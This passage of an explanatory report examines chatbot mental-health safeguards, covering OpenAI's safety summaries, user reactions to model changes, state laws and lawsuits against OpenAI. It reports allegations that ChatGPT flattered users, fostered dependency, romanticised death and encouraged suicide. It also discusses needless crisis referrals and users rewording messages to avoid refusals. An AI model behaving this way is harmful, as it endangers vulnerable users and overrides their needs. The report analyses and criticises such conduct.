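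OpenAI keeps short notes about earlier warning signs, called "safety summaries", separate from ChatGPT's general memory. With such a note, ChatGPT could take into account that a user asking how to find a new home for her dog wrote three days earlier that she wanted to die. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create these notes and how long to use them.

OpenAI tested the updates on simulated high-risk cases. Safe responses to suicide and self-harm improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. For harm to others, the gains were 16% and 52%. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so these figures are hard to interpret. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, and in the second case most responses would still be unsafe.

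The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, across more than 4,000 evaluations. An inaccurate summary can affect later conversations. For example, if it records a novelist's scene as her own plan, ChatGPT may treat her next ordinary request with suspicion, and she may not know why. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the summaries.

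The summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others. A company could keep a similar note for gradual problems, such as "has asked about the same remark on four evenings", which is what the man's assistant needs to know. The note would also record his anxieties, so the company should keep it only with his consent and let him read and delete it. No company appears to have tested this.

### When the safeguard causes the distress

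Safeguards often change how a chatbot behaves mid-conversation, and people who are attached to it notice. Lee and colleagues interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43, and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum with more than 75,000 members. Most of the companions ran on general assistants such as ChatGPT, and none of the interviewees had set out to start a romance.

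In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 with little warning. Posts about model changes and ways to cope with them made up 33.4% of the discussions that Lee and colleagues analysed. The emotional tone of the posts, as scored by software, had been slowly improving before the switch and slowly worsened afterwards. The switch may not explain all of the decline, because the forum was also attracting more outside attention and trolling.

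Participants described companions who had been "lobotomized" or "censored". One felt "made fun of" for oversharing. A safety message can easily make someone feel this way, since it tends to arrive just after they have confided something painful, and in a noticeably colder voice. Some participants suspected that the guardrails were there to protect the company from liability, not to protect users. Others welcomed the change, and one was glad that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

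Few relationships ended over these changes. People learned to phrase messages to avoid refusals, or moved their companion to another company's model. Some praised Grok for its lack of guardrails, although they often disliked its "frat-boy" manner. Grok 4 had the worst average score in the SIM-VAIL tests, so a safeguard that drives a vulnerable person to Grok may leave them less safe. Lee and colleagues recruited from companion communities, so they can't show how common this is among ChatGPT users generally.

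OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers soon after the August switch, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people. Lee and colleagues collected their data before the retirement, but the reaction to the August switch suggests that many would have been upset by it.

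OpenAI also had a safety reason for moving people off GPT-4o. It had described the model as "overly flattering or agreeable", and clinicians had found fewer undesired replies from GPT-5. Keeping a riskier model because people love it would be hard to defend, particularly when their attachment may be part of the risk. But a company can retire a model and still give users plenty of notice, explain the reason plainly and let them save their conversations. When a conversation is routed to a different model partway through, one sentence saying so would at least spare the user from wondering what they did wrong.

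Crisis messages can upset people too, as they did the Reddit user who received helpline links while arguing about a fact. In the worked example, more than nine in ten people who saw a banner would not be at serious risk, so its wording has to suit them as well. It could say "If you're thinking about suicide, you can call or text 988", which offers help that anyone can ignore. It should not say "We've detected that you may be in crisis", because that is a judgement about the person and would usually be wrong. The banner should also appear beside the answer, not replace it, so that people who see it by mistake still get the help they asked for.

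### What the law requires

Several American states now regulate these conversations. Their laws deal mainly with crises and differ in how clearly they cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

| Law | Does it cover general assistants? | Does it address gradual reinforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Probably | Barely: break reminders for known minors |
| New York, Article 47 | Open to argument | Barely: reminders that the companion is an AI |
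| Illinois, therapy act | Only if they offer therapy | Not directly |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, including giving human-like replies, meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The bill exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. ChatGPT does far more than that, so the definition probably covers it. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims also warns that the law may affect chatbots not designed purely for social interaction.

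Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

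From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. The public count won't show how many of those people were in danger or how many others the system missed. A company could double its count by catching more people at risk or by sending more helpline numbers to people who are fine. The law lets users sue over a missing required referral but not over a needless one, so a cautious company has a reason to refer too often.

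New York's law has a similar main requirement. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. According to RCBizJournal, companions must also remind users of every age that they are talking to an AI, at the start of each session and every three hours. Brooks would have seen several of these reminders a day, but he already knew ChatGPT was an AI and mistakenly trusted what it told him about mathematics.

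The law applies to systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, but not to those designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT belongs in the second group, though a user whose ChatGPT remembers her divorce and asks how she is coping could argue that it belongs in the first.

New York has since added Article 48, which the New York State Senate's *General Business Law* lists as a prohibition on unsafe AI companion features for minors. Unlike a rule about crisis referrals, a rule about features could in principle cover designs that build dependence. But Article 48 protects only minors, so it would not have helped Brooks or George Mallon.

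The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* aims to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy and to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI systems. A company can't offer therapy to the public in Illinois through AI alone. This constrains apps presented as therapists, but a general assistant that isn't presented as offering therapy can probably still discuss a user's breakup. The act may therefore restrict specialised mental health apps more than the general assistants that many distressed people use.

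None of these three laws requires a company to check whether its chatbot keeps answering the same anxious question or strengthens a false belief over several weeks. Such a duty would be hard to write because a regulator can check whether a helpline number appeared, but would need to read weeks of private conversation to judge whether reassurance had become a habit. Requiring companies to run long simulated conversations and publish the results might be more practical, and would not involve reading users' private conversations.

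### What the lawsuits allege

By December 1, 2026, San Francisco judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, including Brooks's. Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that the court found common questions of law and fact in the cases. That finding concerns how to manage the cases efficiently, and the court has not decided whether ChatGPT harmed anyone.

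One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (San Francisco Focal, 2026) reports his family's allegations that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death, and neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts. His father said the family had never worried about the technology. Parents who aren't worried have little reason to link their accounts, and a 15-year-old is too young for Trusted Contact, so neither kind of alert would reach a family in that position.

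Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes another suit, which alleges that ChatGPT drove a man with bipolar disorder deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. OpenAI asks people to reserve judgement because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. That is a fair point about any complaint, though a defendant would be expected to make it.

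States are also suing OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general filed separate but coordinated suits on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They also accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to build dependency. These claims, which remain unproven, come closer to addressing confident errors and gradual reinforcement than the safety laws do.

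In the San Francisco cases, much depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff has to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from this standard. The families argue that design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety, are defects.

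Courts took different approaches in earlier social media cases. National Law Review cites two decisions from 2023. In one, a California court found that Facebook was more like a service than a product. In the other, a federal court declined to treat whole platforms as products but examined their individual features. If Schulman followed the second approach, the families could argue that a particular feature, such as memory, was defective without showing that all of ChatGPT is a product.
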